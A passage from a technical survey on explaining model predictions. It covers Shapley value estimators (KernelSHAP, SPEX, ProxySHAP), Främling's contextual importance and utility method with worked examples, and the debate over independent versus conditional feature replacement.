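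β = A⁻¹ · (b − **1** · (**1**ᵀA⁻¹b − v(all) + v(none)) / (**1**ᵀA⁻¹**1**))

Here z is a mask written as a column, A is the average of zzᵀ over the sampled masks, b is the average of z · (v(z) − v(none)), and **1** is a column of ones.

KernelSHAP isn't provably unbiased for a finite sample, because A and b both depend on the same random masks. Using the exact A, which is easy to calculate, gives an unbiased version. On four tabular datasets, however, Covert and Lee found that the unbiased version needed between 24 and about 1,270 times as many samples as the original to reach the same error, and that the original's bias was negligible. The original's advantage is clearest for a model without interactions. The random errors in A and b then cancel completely, so the original gives the exact answer once the sample contains enough different masks, while the unbiased version remains noisy.

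### Reducing the noise

Each time KernelSHAP samples a coalition, it can also query the complement, which keeps the features that the coalition leaves out. Covert and Lee found that this pairing reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of 2.5 to 14 across four datasets, and by a factor of 9 on average.

Pairing works because part of the value function has no effect on Shapley values. Any value function v is the sum of a part that is the same for a coalition and its complement and a part that changes sign between them. Reversing an order flips the sign of each feature's effect on the first part, so these effects average to zero over all orders. The first part still adds noise to an unpaired sample, but complementary pairs cancel it within the sample.

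Permutation sampling can use the same idea by following each random order with its reverse, a technique called antithetic sampling. Suppose a model multiplies two inputs and the baseline is zero. Whichever input comes second gets all the credit, so a single order gives scores of 0 and 1, and averaging an order with its reverse gives the correct 0.5 each. With a fixed baseline, one such pair gives exact Shapley values for any model whose interactions each involve at most two features. For 20 features, the pair requires 40 distinct queries. Interactions among three or more features still leave some noise in the estimates.

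Stratified sampling places a feature in each position of the order equally often, which removes the noise that comes from the feature's position. This works because a Shapley value is the average of the feature's mean effects at each position. The gain is large when the effect depends heavily on position. For example, if the output is 1 only when all 20 features are present, a feature has an effect only when it comes last, and its Shapley value is 0.05. Two hundred random orders estimate this with a standard error of 0.015. In 200 stratified orders, the feature comes last exactly ten times, so the estimate is 0.05 with no error.

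Covert and Lee suggest stopping the sampling when the largest standard error is below a chosen fraction of the gap between the highest and lowest scores, such as 1%. If the scores span 0.3 and single differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, permutation sampling would need about 4,400 orders, or 93,000 queries for 20 features. A threshold of 5% reduces this to about 180 orders and 3,700 queries, which is probably enough to identify the main features. The resulting confidence intervals cover only sampling error, not how much the scores would change under a different replacement rule.

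### Estimators that look for a few interactions

Permutation sampling and KernelSHAP work for any value function, so they can't use regularities in a particular one. Several estimators from 2025 and 2026 assume that a model's output depends on only a few interactions. They try to find those interactions and calculate Shapley values, or other scores, from the resulting formula without querying the model again.

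*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) applies a Fourier transform to the value function v. The transform writes v as a sum of terms, one for each set of features. The sign of a term depends on whether the mask removes an even or odd number of features in that set. With 100 features there are 2¹⁰⁰ terms, but *SPEX* assumes that only a few are large and that those involve few features.

SPEX finds the large terms by choosing masks that combine the terms into a few hundred groups, so that the outputs reveal each group's total. If a group has only one large term, SPEX can identify it by repeating the queries with shifted masks. Each shift flips the sign of the total or leaves it alone, depending on which features the term involves. The pattern of signs works like an error-correcting code, and an algorithm built for noisy communication channels uses it to recover the set of features. SPEX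 then subtracts the terms it has found and searches again.

The number of queries SPEX needs grows with the logarithm of the number of features, so going from 100 features to 1,000 increases it by only half. But with 100 features and interactions among up to five of them, SPEX already needs about 20,000 queries.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces this by assuming that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that a large interaction among three features usually comes with large ones among pairs of them. In two tasks where SPEX had already recovered the interactions, more than 80% of the smaller feature sets that this assumption predicts were among the largest terms. ProxySPEX queries the model with random masks, trains gradient-boosted decision trees to predict the outputs, and extracts the Fourier terms from the trees. Trees suit this structure because they split on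 one feature and then fit further effects within each branch.

For a sentiment classifier and an image-captioning task, ProxySPEX reconstructed the model's outputs as accurately as SPEX with about a tenth of the queries. At that ratio, the 20,000 queries for 100 features would fall to 2,000, enough for only about 20 orders in permutation sampling. Running time fell by a smaller factor, three to five, because fitting the trees also takes time.

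Interactions between words can also explain outputs that scores for single words can't. Kang and colleagues give the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately give both "never" and "fails" positive scores, while SPEX attributes the positive effect to the pair. They also gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. The model wrongly rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two uses of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among those two words together with "pulling" and "lever", which fits the suspicion that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

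Both methods are evaluated by R² on randomly masked inputs. Butler and colleagues report that their method's R² beats that of Lasso without interaction terms by roughly 15% to 25%, and that SHAP's can fall below zero. This test puts SHAP at a disadvantage. Lasso trains on the same kind of random masks that the test uses, while Shapley values have to add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the full and empty inputs, which random masking almost never produces. Still, a negative R² shows that SHAP's scores poorly predict the model's output when half the input is missing.

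The reduction in queries also depends on the value function being sparse, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail when it isn't. With up to 8n·log₂(n) queries for n features, SPEX identified influential features better than Lasso in only one of the four tasks used to test ProxySPEX.

A different weakness of ProxySPEX is that its scores describe the trees, so any error in the trees carries over to the scores. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) use the additivity axiom to correct this in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*. Their method, ProxySHAP, writes the black box's value function as the trees' value function plus a remainder. It calculates the trees' scores exactly, estimates the remainder's scores by sampling, and adds the two. If the trees fit well, the remainder is small and so is its sampling noise. In their tests on 54 datasets, ProxySHAP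 had lower error than ProxySPEX when queries were few. It also had lower error than KernelSHAP-IQ, an extension of KernelSHAP to interactions, when queries were plentiful.

The correction reliably improved scores for single features but sometimes worsened estimates for interactions, because the noise in the estimated remainder grows quickly with the number of features in an interaction. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features. With longer inputs, a user has to choose between the trees' possibly biased estimates and a noisy correction.

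### Whether the average answers the user's question

A rejected loan applicant probably wants to know what would have happened if their income had been higher and everything else had stayed the same. With 20 features, a Shapley value gives only a twentieth of its weight to the case where all the other features keep their real values. On average, about half of the other 19 features have values taken from someone else. The score therefore depends mostly on applications that nobody submitted, and a critic can fairly ask why an average over them should matter to the applicant.

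The usual defence of Shapley values relies on their axioms. Lundberg and Lee conclude that any additive attribution not based on Shapley values must violate consistency or fail to add up to the output. Leave-one-out seems closer to what the applicant asked, but its scores don't add up when features are redundant or work jointly. Dividing the whole gap between this prediction and the average one requires considering the other coalitions, because a feature's effect depends on which others are already present.

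This is a good reply for users who want that gap divided, but the applicant may not be one of them. If the question is what a higher income would have done, one query with a higher income answers it directly, without any axiom. Sarpong and Commey similarly hold that when methods disagree, asking which explanation is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

The axioms also leave the choice of v open. *The Explanation Game* objects that papers on Shapley values justify the formula at length but say little about why they chose a particular game. It also points out that SHAP's version can give substantial scores to features the model doesn't use. This doesn't violate the dummy axiom, which applies to v and not to the model. If v uses conditional draws, a feature the model doesn't use can still change v by carrying information about one it does use.

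There is some evidence that people find the scores useful. In their 2014 paper, Štrumbelj and Kononenko asked 122 computer science students to work out a model's behaviour from seven examples and predict its output for four new cases. The students made significantly better predictions when the examples came with Shapley values. This also held for the 66 students who had a different task the second time, so the improvement wasn't just from repeating the same problem. But the study compared Shapley values only with no explanation, and the models were simple. One predicted how often crickets chirp as a linear function of temperature, with two irrelevant features. For a linear model, changing one feature at a time and comparing with the average gives the same scores, so the result doesn't show that averaging over coalitions helped.

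A feature with a low Shapley value can also still matter to the model. In the running example, an x1 of 0.444 would have a Shapley value of zero because its square root equals the average, 2/3, but changing x1 would still change the output a lot.

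## Contextual importance and utility

An important feature can have a Shapley value of zero because the score combines how far the feature can move the output with whether its current value is favourable. Contextual importance and utility (CIU) measures these separately. Contextual importance (CI) is the range of outputs the model gives when one feature varies and the others stay fixed, as a fraction of the whole output range. Contextual utility (CU) is the position of the current output within that feature's range, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best.

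### Origins in decision theory

CIU grew out of a project to choose an industrial waste disposal site in the Rhône-Alpes region of France, described in *Decision Theory Meets Explainable AI* (Främling, 2020). Experts and regional decision makers had set 15 criteria, on matters such as geology, cost and effects on residents, for judging more than 3,000 candidate sites. Tens of decision makers disagreed about how much each criterion should count. The project ran two standard decision methods and a rule-based expert system in parallel, and a main criterion for choosing between them was how well each could explain its results.

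Many such methods score an option with a weighted sum:

u = w₁·u₁(x₁) + … + wₙ·uₙ(xₙ)

The weight wᵢ is the importance of criterion i, and the utility function uᵢ turns the criterion's raw value into a score between 0 and 1. *Cognitive Perspectives on Context-based Decisions and Explanations* (2021) uses trousers as an example. For someone with a 30-inch waist, size 30 has a high utility, and sizes well above or below it have a low one. A person can explain a weighted sum by naming the criteria with large weights and saying how well the option scores on each.

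The weights came from people, however, so anyone who disliked the result could call it subjective. According to *Explanations of Black-Box Model Predictions by Contextual Importance and Utility* (Anjomshoae, Främling and Najjar, 2019), this made a neural network trained on existing sites attractive. But a neural network has no single weight or utility function for each criterion. Främling proposed measuring their equivalents from outside the network, at the one input being explained.

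Främling first presented contextual importance and utility (CIU) in a 1992 thesis and defined it formally in 1996. It attracted little interest at the time. Most researchers were trying to extract rules from whole networks, and Främling recalls that the audience at a 1995 conference saw no use in explaining single outputs. He left the topic after his doctorate, and no paper on CIU appeared between 1996 and 2019, when he returned to it because interest in explaining AI had revived.

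### The formulas

For an input x with output y, the two scores of feature i are

CI = (ymaxᵢ − yminᵢ) / (ymax − ymin)

CU = (y − yminᵢ) / (ymaxᵢ − yminᵢ)

Here yminᵢ and ymaxᵢ are the lowest and highest outputs the model gives as feature i takes all its permitted values while the other features stay fixed. The whole output range runs from ymin to ymax. For a probability this range is 0 to 1, and for a quantity such as a house price the analyst usually uses the lowest and highest prices in the training data.

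For a weighted sum, these formulas give back the original weights and utilities. For example, if y = 0.3x1 + 0.7x2 and both inputs range from 0 to 1, the CIs at the point (0.7, 0.8) are 0.3 and 0.7, and the CUs are 0.7 and 0.8. In a curved model, both scores can change from one input to the next, which is why Främling calls them contextual. His example is outdoor temperature, which matters a lot to a person's comfort until they go indoors.

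CU as written assumes that a higher output is better. A house buyer who wants a low price needs 1 − CU instead. The early formula did not cover this case, and *Contextual Importance and Utility* (Främling, 2022) corrected it.

LIME and SHAP give a single signed score per feature, so to compare CIU with them Främling and his co-authors added a third quantity, contextual influence:

φ = CI × (CU − reference)

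Influence is measured against a neutral CU, which is 0.5 by default. A feature has positive influence when its current value is better than neutral, and the influence is large only if the feature is also important. Some papers double φ so that it runs from −1 to 1 instead of −0.5 to 0.5. Främling's *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI* (2023) uses the doubled scale in some tables and the original scale in others, so anyone comparing published values has to check the scale first.

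### The running example

At the point (0.1, 0.2), the output y = (√x1 + x2²)/2 is 0.178. Raising x1 from 0 to 1 takes the output from 0.02 to 0.52, and raising x2 from 0 to 1 takes it from 0.158 to 0.658.

| | x1 = 0.1 | x2 = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CI | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| CU | 0.316 | 0.04 |
| Influence, reference 0.5 | −0.092 | −0.230 |
| Influence, reference = the feature's mean utility | −0.175 | −0.147 |
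| Shapley value | −0.175 | −0.147 |

The two inputs have equal CI. CI depends only on how far the output can move as an input varies, which is 0.5 for both, and not on how steep the curve is at any particular place. By contrast, the gradient at this point was about four times as large for x1 as for x2, and the linear fit over the whole square ranked x2 first.

With a reference of 0.5, x2 has the larger negative influence. This reverses the Shapley order, entirely because of the choice of reference. √x1 averages 2/3 over its range and x2² averages 1/3, so a CU of 0.5 is below average for x1 and above average for x2. If the reference is each feature's mean utility, the influences equal the Shapley values.

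Främling prefers a constant because it needs no data and has a plain meaning, halfway between the worst and best results this feature can produce. The mean utility requires knowing how often each value occurs. An outsider with only query access may not know this, which would be a reason to accept the constant.

### Why the match fails when features interact

The equality with Shapley values holds for every additive model, meaning one of the form f(x) = g₁(x₁) + … + gₙ(xₙ). Varying feature i moves such a model's output by the range of gᵢ, whatever the other features are. Putting this into the formulas gives

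CI × (CU − mean CU) = (gᵢ(xᵢ) − average of gᵢ) / (ymax − ymin)

The numerator is the feature's effect minus its average effect. In a model without interactions, this difference is the feature's Shapley value. Dividing by the denominator expresses the difference as a share of the output range. That range is 1 in the running example, so the division doesn't change the value.

For a model of any form, the same substitution gives

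φ = (y − average output when feature i is redrawn and the others stay fixed) / (ymax − ymin)

This is the leave-one-out score when the left-out input is replaced with values drawn from other data rows. So contextual influence with a mean-utility reference is leave-one-out on a different scale, and it differs from the Shapley value whenever leave-one-out does. The table gives results for three small models, which are OR, XOR (which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1) and the product of the inputs. The inputs to OR and XOR are equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the inputs to the product are uniform between 0 and 1.

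| Model and input | CI of each feature | Influence of each, mean reference | Shapley value of each | Output minus average output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x1 OR x2 at (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| x1 XOR x2 at (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| x1 · x2 at (1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.75 |

The redundancy problem recurs in the OR row. Neither input can change the output alone, so both get a CI of zero, and CU is zero divided by zero. In the other two rows, the influences add up to more than the gap they would have to split. Främling himself published the CI and CU values for OR and XOR, and he accepts that products of CI and CU need not add up to the output. Utility theory requires additivity, but he argues that an explanation of a model with interactions must drop this requirement.

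He also used a more complicated, sombrero-shaped ripple function to argue that influence scores are unreliable. At the point he chose, x1 had a negative contextual influence but a positive Shapley value. This disagreement again depends on the reference. The function averages about 0.09 as x1 varies, below its output of 0.128 at that point, so the contextual influence would also have been positive with a mean-utility reference.

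### Groups of features as intermediate concepts

An analyst can also vary several features together. The CI of a group is the range of outputs that the group can produce, divided by the model's full output range. For the OR model at (1, 1), the CI of the pair is correctly 1, although the CI of each feature alone is 0.

Främling calls a named group of features an intermediate concept. For example, petal length and petal width might become "petal size and shape". The analyst can then explain the output in terms of concepts, and each concept in terms of its features. To measure a feature's importance within a concept, the analyst divides the feature's output range by the concept's output range instead of the whole output range. The analyst can use different sets of concepts to explain the same model to different readers. Concepts also fix the problem of a category stored as several yes/no columns,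 since the analyst can vary those columns as one feature.

In 2020 Främling applied this to a neural network that sorts irises into three species using four measurements. The example flower was a typical Virginica, and the network gave it a probability of 0.830 of being Virginica and 0.012 of being Setosa.

| What varies | CI for Virginica | CU for Virginica | CI for Setosa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
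| Sepal length | 0.309 | 0.990 | 0.067 |
| Sepal width | 0.278 | 0.880 | 0.044 |
| Petal length | 0.638 | 0.995 | 0.314 |
| Petal width | 0.448 | 0.729 | 0.061 |
| Sepal size and shape | 0.399 | 0.910 | 0.087 |
| Petal size and shape | 0.903 | 0.809 | 0.408 |
| All four measurements | 0.920 | 0.886 | 0.869 |

Petal length matters most for Virginica and already has almost the best possible value. When the whole range is 1, yminᵢ = y − CI × CU, so a different petal length could lower the probability from 0.83 to about 0.20 but could hardly raise it.

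The four single-feature CIs for Virginica add up to 1.67. In an additive model whose outputs fill the whole range they would add up to exactly 1, so the excess is a sign of interactions. Several measurements could each change the classification by themselves. For Setosa the CIs add up to only 0.49, although all four measurements together have a CI of 0.869. Changing one measurement can raise the probability of Setosa to at most about 0.32, but changing all four can raise it to about 0.87. A CI is therefore not a share of a total, and Främling left open whether to rescale CIs so that they add up to 1.

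Concepts are most useful when many features are correlated. *Contextual Importance and Utility in Python* (Främling, 2024), which documents the py-ciu package, explains a model that predicts house prices in Ames, Iowa, from 80 features. Many of the features overlap, so each has a small CI even when a group of them has a large one. Främling groups them under names such as "garage", "basement" and "house condition". To explain why the model valued one house at $740,222 and another at $568,000, he uses the second house's CUs as the reference for the first. The first house's basement comes out 0.14 better, although he admits that it isn't obvious what a difference of that size means for a basement.

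The groups in this example came from common sense. They suit the reader of the explanation, but features that interact in the model may end up in different groups. With 80 features there are 3,160 pairs to check, and far more groups of three or four. CIU measures only the groups an analyst specifies, whereas methods such as SPEX search for interactions automatically.

### The null explanation

Främling's main argument against influence scores is that they can all be zero even when every feature matters. He tested this in 2023 with f = 0.4x1 + 0.3x2 + 0.2x3 + 0.1x4 at the point where every feature is 0.5. Each feature is at its average value, so every Shapley value is zero. The CI values at the same point are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

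In practice the sampled scores were slightly off zero. Over 50 runs, the Shapley estimates averaged within 0.004 of zero, and their signs changed at random between runs. Because the axis of a bar chart is scaled to fit the values, this noise looked like an explanation. Främling later called this problem the null explanation.

A defender of Shapley values can answer that zero is correct if the question is why this prediction differs from the average, because it doesn't. Främling distinguishes importance and utility from influence with the example of a student's average grade. A course's credits are its importance, and the student's grade in it is its utility. Influence enters the calculation only when someone chooses other students to compare with. The null explanation is a fault only when the user wanted to know which courses count, but a chart labelled "feature importance" suggests that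 it shows this.

CI can also return an empty explanation when inputs are redundant. At (1, 1) in the OR model, every CI is zero, although every Shapley value is positive. Shapley values give empty explanations when the inputs are average.

The Titanic example in py-ciu shows what reporting both CI and CU adds. A random forest gives an eight-year-old boy travelling alone in first class a 61.0% chance of survival, compared with the dataset average of 40.4%. The last column of the table is calculated from CI, CU and the prediction of 0.61.

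| Feature | CI | CU | Reachable probability of survival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age (8) | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.00 to 0.67 |
| Sex (male) | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.61 to 0.88 |
| Parents or children aboard (0) | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.61 to 0.80 |
| Fare (72) | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.48 to 0.66 |
| Siblings or spouses aboard (0) | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.52 to 0.68 |
| Class (first) | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.60 to 0.68 |

The boy's age does most to explain the high prediction, because almost any other age would lower it. Changing his sex could raise the prediction the most. The package draws each feature as a pale bar of length CI, with a solid bar covering the fraction of it given by CU. The uncovered part shows how much the output could still rise if that feature changed. For a loan application, the same chart would suggest which details are worth trying to change first, but not what to change them to or whether the applicant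 could change them.

Främling set the reference for this example to the average survival probability, 0.404, saying that SHAP uses the same one. The influence of age is then 0.67 × (0.91 − 0.404) = 0.34, and that of sex is −0.11. But SHAP compares the output with 0.404, whereas contextual influence compares each feature's CU with 0.404, so the two methods can give quite different results. In the running example, where the average output is 0.5, a reference of 0.5 gave influences of −0.092 and −0.230, while the Shapley values are −0.175 and −0.147.

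py-ciu can also turn the scores into sentences, using thresholds that the user may set. These need checking. In the published sample, the text describes the fare's CU of 0.72 as lower than average and the 0.56 for siblings as higher than average.

### Searching for the lowest and highest output

CIU's only estimation problem is to find yminᵢ and ymaxᵢ. By default, py-ciu does it as follows:

1. For a categorical feature, take every possible value. For a numerical one, take the lowest and highest permitted values, which usually come from the training data.
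2. For a group of features, take every combination of these values. The combinations of lowest and highest values are the corners of the region to search.
3. If this gives fewer than 100 samples, fill up with random values.
4. Add the input being explained.
5. Query the model with all of them and keep the lowest and highest outputs.

If the output only rises or only falls as a feature increases, querying the model at the feature's lowest and highest values gives the output's exact range. For 20 such features, 41 queries would be enough, compared with 4,200 for the 200 random orders in the permutation-sampling example. The package's default settings use about 2,000 queries because a model may not behave this simply.

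When the output peaks somewhere inside the feature's range, finding the peak depends on which values are drawn at random. If the peak covers 1% of the range, the chance that 100 uniform draws all miss it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Reducing this to 1% takes about 460 draws. A sample can miss the true maximum or minimum but can't go beyond it, so the estimated output range is never too wide and CI is never too high. Averaging repeated runs removes the noise from a Shapley estimate, but it doesn't remove this bias.

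Groups of features make the problem worse. Seven numerical features have 2⁷ = 128 corners, which is more than the default of 100 samples, and ten have 1,024. The package then adds no random values, so apart from the current input it tests only extreme combinations. Trousers, for example, fit worst at the smallest and largest sizes and best in the middle, so the corners alone would suggest that size hardly matters to fit. An analyst who uses large groups should therefore raise the number of samples well above the number of corners. Extreme combinations are also the least likely to resemble training data. Främling divides this risk into three cases according to whether the model's output stays within its normal bounds.

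*Context-specific sampling method for contextual explanations* (Madhikermi, Malhi and Främling, 2021) presents a method meant to find narrow peaks with fewer queries. The method sorts the training data into layers by its cumulative joint distribution and draws real rows from each layer in proportion to the layer's share of the data. The test used an artificial model whose output spikes only when one feature is between 2,990 and 3,005 and another is above 13. Uniform sampling didn't find the spike until it used 250 samples, while the new method found it with 50.

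The test favoured the method. In 200 of the 600 data rows, the first feature differed from 3,000 by less than one unit, so any method that samples real rows would soon have found the spike. The input being explained was also on the spike, and py-ciu always includes that input in its search, so it would have found the maximum immediately. The method also requires training data, which removes one of CIU's practical advantages.

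Randomness in a model's outputs biases the search in the opposite direction, because noise tends to raise the highest output found and lower the lowest. If each output has a standard error of 0.05, the outputs of a hundred queries will typically span about 0.25 even if the model ignores the feature, giving the feature a CI of 0.25 instead of zero. Estimating a token's probability from 16 samples gives a standard error of 0.125, which would produce a false CI of around 0.6. Repeating each query and averaging the results reduces the error but multiplies the number of queries.

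### Extremes that rarely occur

CI is based on a range of outputs, so an output that one person in a thousand could get counts as much as one that half the population gets. In a 2023 experiment, for example, Främling trained a model on the Adult dataset to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then averaged CIs and absolute Shapley values over 500 people. Capital gains made up 29.9% of the total average CI, and marital status made up 10.4%. Their shares of the total average absolute Shapley value were 14.0% and 22.7%.

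Främling considers the Shapley figure for marital status hard to explain and the CI for capital gains reasonable, since a large gain greatly raises the predicted probability. But few people have large capital gains, while marital status often differs between people. Marital status therefore probably accounts for more of the differences between actual predictions, even though capital gains could change a prediction more. Someone looking for the feature that can change a prediction most would want the CI ranking, while someone auditing how the model treats its population would want the Shapley ranking.

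CI also depends on which values the analyst permits. If the limits come from the training data, one extreme row can widen a feature's range and raise its CI for every input. An analyst can set narrower limits, such as the middle 95% of values or the incomes a particular applicant might realistically reach in a year. CI is then more practical, but the user needs to know which limits the analyst chose.

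### The evidence for CIU

Främling claims that CIU is guaranteed to be faithful to the model because it uses no surrogate, so the only possible error is in estimating the minimum and maximum. CI and CU do describe the black box itself, and a user can check them by plotting the output against one feature. But the guarantee applies only to CIU's own definition of importance. A Shapley value computed from enough samples is equally faithful to the Shapley definition, and CI gives zero to both inputs of the OR model even when it is measured perfectly.

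The same difficulty affects the most direct comparison of the methods. In *Comparison of Contextual Importance and Utility with LIME and Shapley Values*, Främling, Westberg and colleagues (2021) explained one prediction from each of three datasets and judged each explanation by whether it was in line with the output and whether it matched the model's observed behaviour.

LIME did worst. For an iris that the model gave zero probability of being Setosa, it reported that petal width had a substantial positive influence, and its R² was below 0.1 for all three species. For a house in Boston, it ranked first a yes/no feature for whether the house bordered the Charles River, which the authors call a clear error. CIU and Shapley values gave similar results in both cases. For the boy on the Titanic, the authors judged that Shapley values greatly overestimated the effect of age and so failed the second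 criterion.

The plots used to judge "observed behaviour" vary one feature and hold the others fixed. CI and CU are read directly off those plots, so CIU was almost certain to agree with them. A Shapley value also averages over cases where the other features change, which a one-feature plot doesn't show. The finding about LIME is more convincing because LIME's low R² is a failure by its own standard.

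The 2023 stability tests have a similar limitation. Over 50 runs on the same input, contextual influence hardly varied, while Shapley values and LIME varied a lot. CIU is stable largely because it queries the same end values every time, so it would be just as stable on a model where it always missed a peak. CIU was also 2 to 57 times faster than Shapley values at estimating importance across a dataset, though Främling notes that these times depend partly on the software packages.

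Nearly all of this evidence comes from the method's inventor. Främling wrote or co-wrote every CIU study described here, as well as the papers that extend the method to images, *ciu.image* (Främling, Knapič and Malhi, 2021), and to emotion detection, *Exploring Contextual Importance and Utility in Explaining Affect Detection* (Fouladgar, Alirezaie and Främling, 2021). This is common for a method with a small following, but it means that few people without a stake in the result have looked for its failures.

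Some published numbers contain errors that a second team would probably have caught. Anjomshoae and colleagues list the CU and the range of outputs for four features of one car, a Volkswagen Passat. The car has a single preference score, so the CU and range in each row should work out to the same score. They give 57 for price and 24 for power.

In 2024 Främling listed user studies and a version for natural language as future work. A number in a table has a lowest and a highest value, but a sentence in a prompt does not, so the analyst would have to choose a list of replacement sentences and take the range of outputs over that list. Adding a replacement to the list can widen the range but never narrow it, so one strange sentence that produces an extreme answer would be enough to give almost any part of a prompt a CI close to 1.

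## Sampled inputs that the model was never trained on

Strange replacements can distort other scores besides CI. Methods that average over many queries are less sensitive to any one query, but their scores can still depend largely on inputs that look nothing like the training data. Two small models show how much this can matter.

### Two models that agree on every real input

Suppose a dataset has two yes/no columns, x1 and x2, and half of its rows are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). The models f = x1 and g = x1 + 10(x1 − x2) return the same output on every row because x1 − x2 is always zero, so testing on held-out rows can't distinguish them. They differ only at (1, 0), where f returns 1 and g returns 11, and at (0, 1), where f returns 0 and g returns −10.

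To explain the output at (1, 1), the analyst has to choose how to replace a removed feature's value. The earlier rule, independent replacement (called marginal or interventional in most papers), draws the new value from any data row. Conditional replacement draws only from rows that match the kept features. Since the two columns are always equal, conditional replacement puts the removed value back.

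| Features kept at (1, 1) | v for f, independent | v for g, independent | v for f and g, conditional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 only | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0.5 | −4.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley values (x1, x2)** | (0.5, 0) | (5.5, −5) | (0.25, 0.25) |

With x1 kept and x2 drawn independently, g returns 1 half the time and 11 the other half, which averages 6. Adding x1 therefore raises g's expected output by 5.5 whether x1 is added first (from 0.5 to 6) or second (from −4.5 to 1).

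Each pair of Shapley values adds up to 0.5, the difference between this output and the average output. But the explanations for f and g are very different under independent replacement and identical under conditional replacement.

The CIs of f are 1 and 0. For g, lowering x1 to 0 changes the output from 1 to −10, and lowering x2 to 0 changes it from 1 to 11, so the features can change the output by 11 and 10 respectively. Outputs in the training data range only from 0 to 1, so the CIs of g are 11 and 10. A CI is a fraction of the whole output range and should never exceed 1, so these values mean that some of the queries pushed the model outside its normal behaviour. A Shapley value of 5.5 is a less obvious warning, because Shapley values have no fixed upper limit.

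### The case for "true to the model"

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the same dataset and the model f to argue for independent replacement. Their argument has four steps:

1. An attribution should explain the program that turns inputs into an output, and not the relations between features in the world.
2. Within that program the inputs cause the output, whatever causes what outside the computer.
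3. To measure the effect of a cause, we have to consider setting it by hand, which leaves the other inputs with their usual distribution.
4. The analyst should therefore draw the removed features without regard to the kept ones.

The third step relies on a distinction between observing and intervening, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl made precise. A high reading on a barometer is a sign of good weather, but pushing the needle up does not improve the weather. Similarly, if we see that x1 is 1, we can infer that x2 is 1 too, but typing a 1 into the first field of a query does not change the second field. Conditional replacement treats the kept features as observations, and Janzing and colleagues think it should treat them as interventions.

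In their example, conditional replacement wrongly gives x2 a score of 0.25 in f, although f does not use x2. This is a simple case of an unused feature getting a nonzero score, which *The Explanation Game* objected to.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional replacement and used independent replacement as an approximation because it was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues conclude that independent replacement is the correct method, and that attempts to improve the approximation made SHAP worse.

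They also report experiments on linear models, in which independent replacement gave much smaller errors than conditional replacement. They took a feature's correct score to be its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is exactly what independent replacement computes for a linear model. For g, this formula gives 11 × 0.5 = 5.5 and −10 × 0.5 = −5. The experiments add little to the argument, because anyone who doubts that these scores are correct would also doubt the test.

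### The case for "true to the data"

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue for the opposite rule. The data manifold is the set of feature combinations that can really occur, here just (0, 0) and (1, 1). Their case amounts to this:

1. Training shapes a model's behaviour only on inputs like the training data. Elsewhere, its outputs may be wild.
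2. What matters about a model is how it behaves on real inputs.
3. Two models that agree on all real inputs should therefore have the same explanation.
4. Conditional replacement guarantees this because it never queries the model anywhere else.

Correlated data allow many such models. If n features vary in only d independent ways, they satisfy n − d constraints, and adding a multiple of any constraint to a model doesn't change its output on real data. In the example, the constraint is x1 − x2 = 0, and g is f + 10(x1 − x2).

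The third step matters most when one of the features is sensitive. Suppose x1 is a person's sex and x2 is a perfect proxy for it. A third model, h = x2, doesn't use sex as an input but gives the same output as f for every real person. Independent replacement gives sex a score of 0.5 in f and zero in h, while conditional replacement gives it 0.25 in both. Frye and colleagues found the same pattern in census data. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. The two versions made the same prediction on 98.5% of the data. After fine-tuning, the average score for sex fell to zero with independent replacement but hardly changed with conditional replacement.

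A model can behave differently on sampled inputs than on real ones, which can mislead an explainer, as *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) illustrates.

Frye and colleagues also tested both rules on a problem with a known answer. They generated data with 20 features, each a noisy reading of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In 1% of the rows, the first five features were readings of the opposite value, which made those rows outliers. A tree-based outlier detector classified every row correctly. They counted an explanation as correct if those five features got the five largest Shapley values. With independent replacement, a quarter of the explanations were wrong when there was hardly any noise, and two-thirds at the highest noise level. Far fewer were wrong with conditional replacement.

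Splicing half of one row into half of another often mixes readings of 0 with readings of 1, which makes the spliced row itself an outlier. The detector then reports outliers that the sampling procedure created. This is good evidence that independent replacement can obscure why a row is unusual. But the experiment defined the correct answer by how the data arose, which suits conditional replacement, and the researchers could draw from the exact distribution because they had specified it themselves.

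The second step of the argument is the easiest to attack, because real inputs change after deployment. If a new version of a form leaves x2 blank and the software records a 0, g will start returning 11. We could have predicted this only by querying g at points like (1, 0). Conditional replacement hides this difference between f and g.

### Matching the rule to the question

Both objections are correct. Conditional replacement can give credit to a feature the model never uses, and independent replacement can give credit for behaviour that never occurs. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) concludes that neither rule is right in general and that the choice depends on what the user wants to know.

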